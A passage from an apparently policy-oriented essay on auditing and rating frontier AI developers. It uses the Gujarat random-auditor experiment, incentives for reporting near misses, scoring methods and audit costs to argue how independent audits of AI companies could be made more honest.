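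The table lists what the scheme's designers expect each level to detect, not measured results. Several contributors work for organisations that test or rate AI developers and could gain business from the scheme. They also admit that their cost figures are very uncertain. But under the scheme, an auditor must at least state which lies the company could have told without being caught, which today's letter grades do not require.

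### Raters depend on the companies they rate

An auditor with full access may still write a lenient report for a client who could hire someone else next year. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008 were in that position. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

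Researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

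The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for audits in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system with four parts:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
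- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this could happen, but the visits were unannounced, and half of them came within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

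Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention.

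| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings truly within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% (not a significant difference) |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors. But the auditors still reported far too many readings just below the limit.

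Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

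The share of readings within the limit hardly changed because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power and water in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore mattered most to the worst polluters. If an insurer audited AI developers honestly but raised the premium only after a disastrous result, most developers would have little reason to improve.

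The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show which of them had an effect. The auditors' readings at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could take the money and keep inventing readings. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

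This is still the strongest evidence for any remedy in this area, because it shows that the reform led to honest reports and then to less pollution. It transfers to AI best where a second team can repeat a measurement. For example, if an auditor reports that nobody could reach the model weights through a contractor's account, another team can try. The evidence transfers less well to questions such as whether a company's safety culture is good, because two experts could honestly disagree about the answer.

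The random check could cover part of each audit instead of a few whole companies. Suppose an audit of one developer produces 40 findings and a second team rechecks eight of them, chosen at random. If five of the 40 are false, the second team has about a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which the supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. A developer's board could agree to have a few harmless faults planted in its access records, such as an approval from an employee who was on holiday. The results would show how observant its auditor is and provide the first measurements of whether AAL-2 audits find more than AAL-1 audits do.

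Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 34 audit firms worked in the second year, because few organisations can examine a frontier developer and learning how one works takes a long time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, which would spread that effort over several years but also give auditors more time to become friendly with the staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require an outside source of payment only from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-2, it relies on weaker protections, including waiting periods before auditors take jobs at the companies and a limit on how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client. The results from Gujarat are a reason to require outside payment below AAL-3 too.

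### When an honest report costs money

A developer learns from near misses only if staff report them, and a rater who lowers the score for each report gives managers a reason to discourage reporting. Suppose a reported near miss would add $200,000 to a developer's premium, and an auditor would discover a hidden one 5 per cent of the time. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $200,000 / 0.05, or $4 million. If better log checks raise the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, a penalty above $1 million is enough. If the insurer promises not to raise the premium for promptly reported near misses, even a small penalty makes reporting cheaper than hiding.

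Penalties for not reporting work badly without checks. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit its audit could lose its electricity and water, yet between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each half of the experiment submitted nothing in a given year. Some claimed the rule did not apply to them, some had closed, and others took the risk. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were the ones that did not submit audits. American nuclear operators almost always report, but government inspectors work at their sites.

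A penalty for concealment can also give a company a reason not to look for near misses, because it cannot conceal what it never noticed. A rater can counter this by scoring the share of near misses that the company's own staff found, instead of the total number. In the earlier example of two developers, this measure would favour A, whose staff found most of its near misses, even though A's list was longer.

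Protected reporting, which American pilots have, removes much of the fear of reporting failures, but it has limits for AI. Because there are only nine frontier developers, a detailed account of a breach may identify an unnamed company. Protection could also shield a reckless developer that reported the same failure every month and never fixed it.

A workable arrangement would protect developers when they report a problem, but not when they fail to act on it. They would send full accounts of near misses to a body that neither rates nor insures them, which would share the lessons with the whole industry. The insurer would learn only how many serious problems remained unresolved past an agreed date. Developers would have to report events that hurt someone and thefts of model weights directly to the authorities, with no protection. Staff would also need a way to report problems without going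 through their managers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels for whistleblowers. It also says that auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

This arrangement would give the insurer less information than it could demand. But if the insurer demanded all the details and used them to set the price, developers would stop supplying any within a year or two.

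### Fixed weights or expert judgement

SaferAI gives each of its criteria a fixed weight, while the Future of Life Institute lets its experts decide what matters within each domain. Fixed weights make a score easy to check and hard to skew in favour of a particular company, but they also let a developer work out the cheapest way to gain points. If a new policy document and a night shift to monitor access logs each earn three points, but the document costs $20,000 and the night shift costs $1 million, a company that cares only about its score will choose the document.

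An expert can notice when a document lacks substance, but experts also have favourites, disagree with one another and change their minds from year to year.

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for decades. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that used both to predict things such as illness or success at college. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. This favours fixed weights, but the support is weaker for AI safety ratings, because researchers could fit many of those formulas to past outcomes and there are no past AI catastrophes to fit a rating's weights to. Patients also rarely change their symptoms to get a better score, while AI developers might change their practices just to raise their ratings.

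A sensible compromise is to calculate the score with fixed weights and let experts adjust it by up to, say, ten points out of 100, with a written reason for each change. The rater would publish both the original and adjusted scores. After a few years of staged break-ins and drills, someone could check whether the adjusted scores matched the results better than the originals. If they did not, the rater should stop allowing adjustments.

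### When to retire an indicator

Ratings tend to grow, because adding an item is easier than admitting that an old one was useless. A rater could prevent this with a rule that each indicator has to earn its place:

1. Before using an indicator, the rater names an independent measure that it should track. A score for access controls might have to track how far hired attackers get, and a score for incident planning how long staff take to contain a surprise drill. The measure must not come from the documents that produced the score.
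2. The rater sets a minimum useful correlation in advance, for example 0.3, and a date for the check.
3. If the evidence rules out a correlation that high, the indicator leaves the score.
4. If the evidence is inconclusive, the indicator keeps half its weight until a second check. If that is inconclusive too, the rater may go on publishing the information but stops scoring it.

The fourth step matters most, because nine companies are usually too few to settle the question. If the observed correlation among nine developers is zero, the true correlation could still be as high as 0.66. Ruling out a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 44 independent comparisons, even if the observed correlation were zero. A rater might get that many by comparing teams within a large developer.

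Some bad indicators will also pass by chance. If a rater checked 65 worthless criteria at the usual significance level, one or two would appear to track their measures in the right direction. A second check on new data would remove most of these.

The rule needs an exception for practices that everyone has adopted. If all nine developers require two people to approve any copying of the weights, and all nine follow the requirement, the indicator cannot correlate with anything because it no longer varies. The practice may still be preventing thefts, so the rater should remove it from the score and make it a condition of being rated. Medicare similarly drops hospital quality measures once nearly all hospitals do so well on them that the measures no longer separate good hospitals from bad. The rater should still check the practice occasionally, since staff may stop following it once it no longer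 earns points.

### What the remedies cost

The reform in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant, counting the extra work by auditors and engineers and the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at about $7,300 per plant but call their figures far from definitive.

An audit of a frontier developer costs hundreds of times as much. By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, one AAL-2 audit a year for each of nine developers would cost at least $9 million, and repeating a fifth of the work might add about $2 million. In the earlier hypothetical example, a good security score saved one developer $5 million a year in premiums, so an insurer offering that discount could easily justify spending $1 million to check the score. A nonprofit that publishes grades would have more trouble raising the money and will probably keep relying on documents.

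These remedies have drawbacks besides expense. Rotating and retiring indicators makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Protected reports keep information from customers and journalists who might have used it well. Deep access also creates security risks, because auditors learn weaknesses in a developer's defences that a thief could exploit, and an auditor with several clients may carry one company's secrets to another. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. A rater assessing how well a developer protects its weights should therefore also test the security of the firm that audits it.
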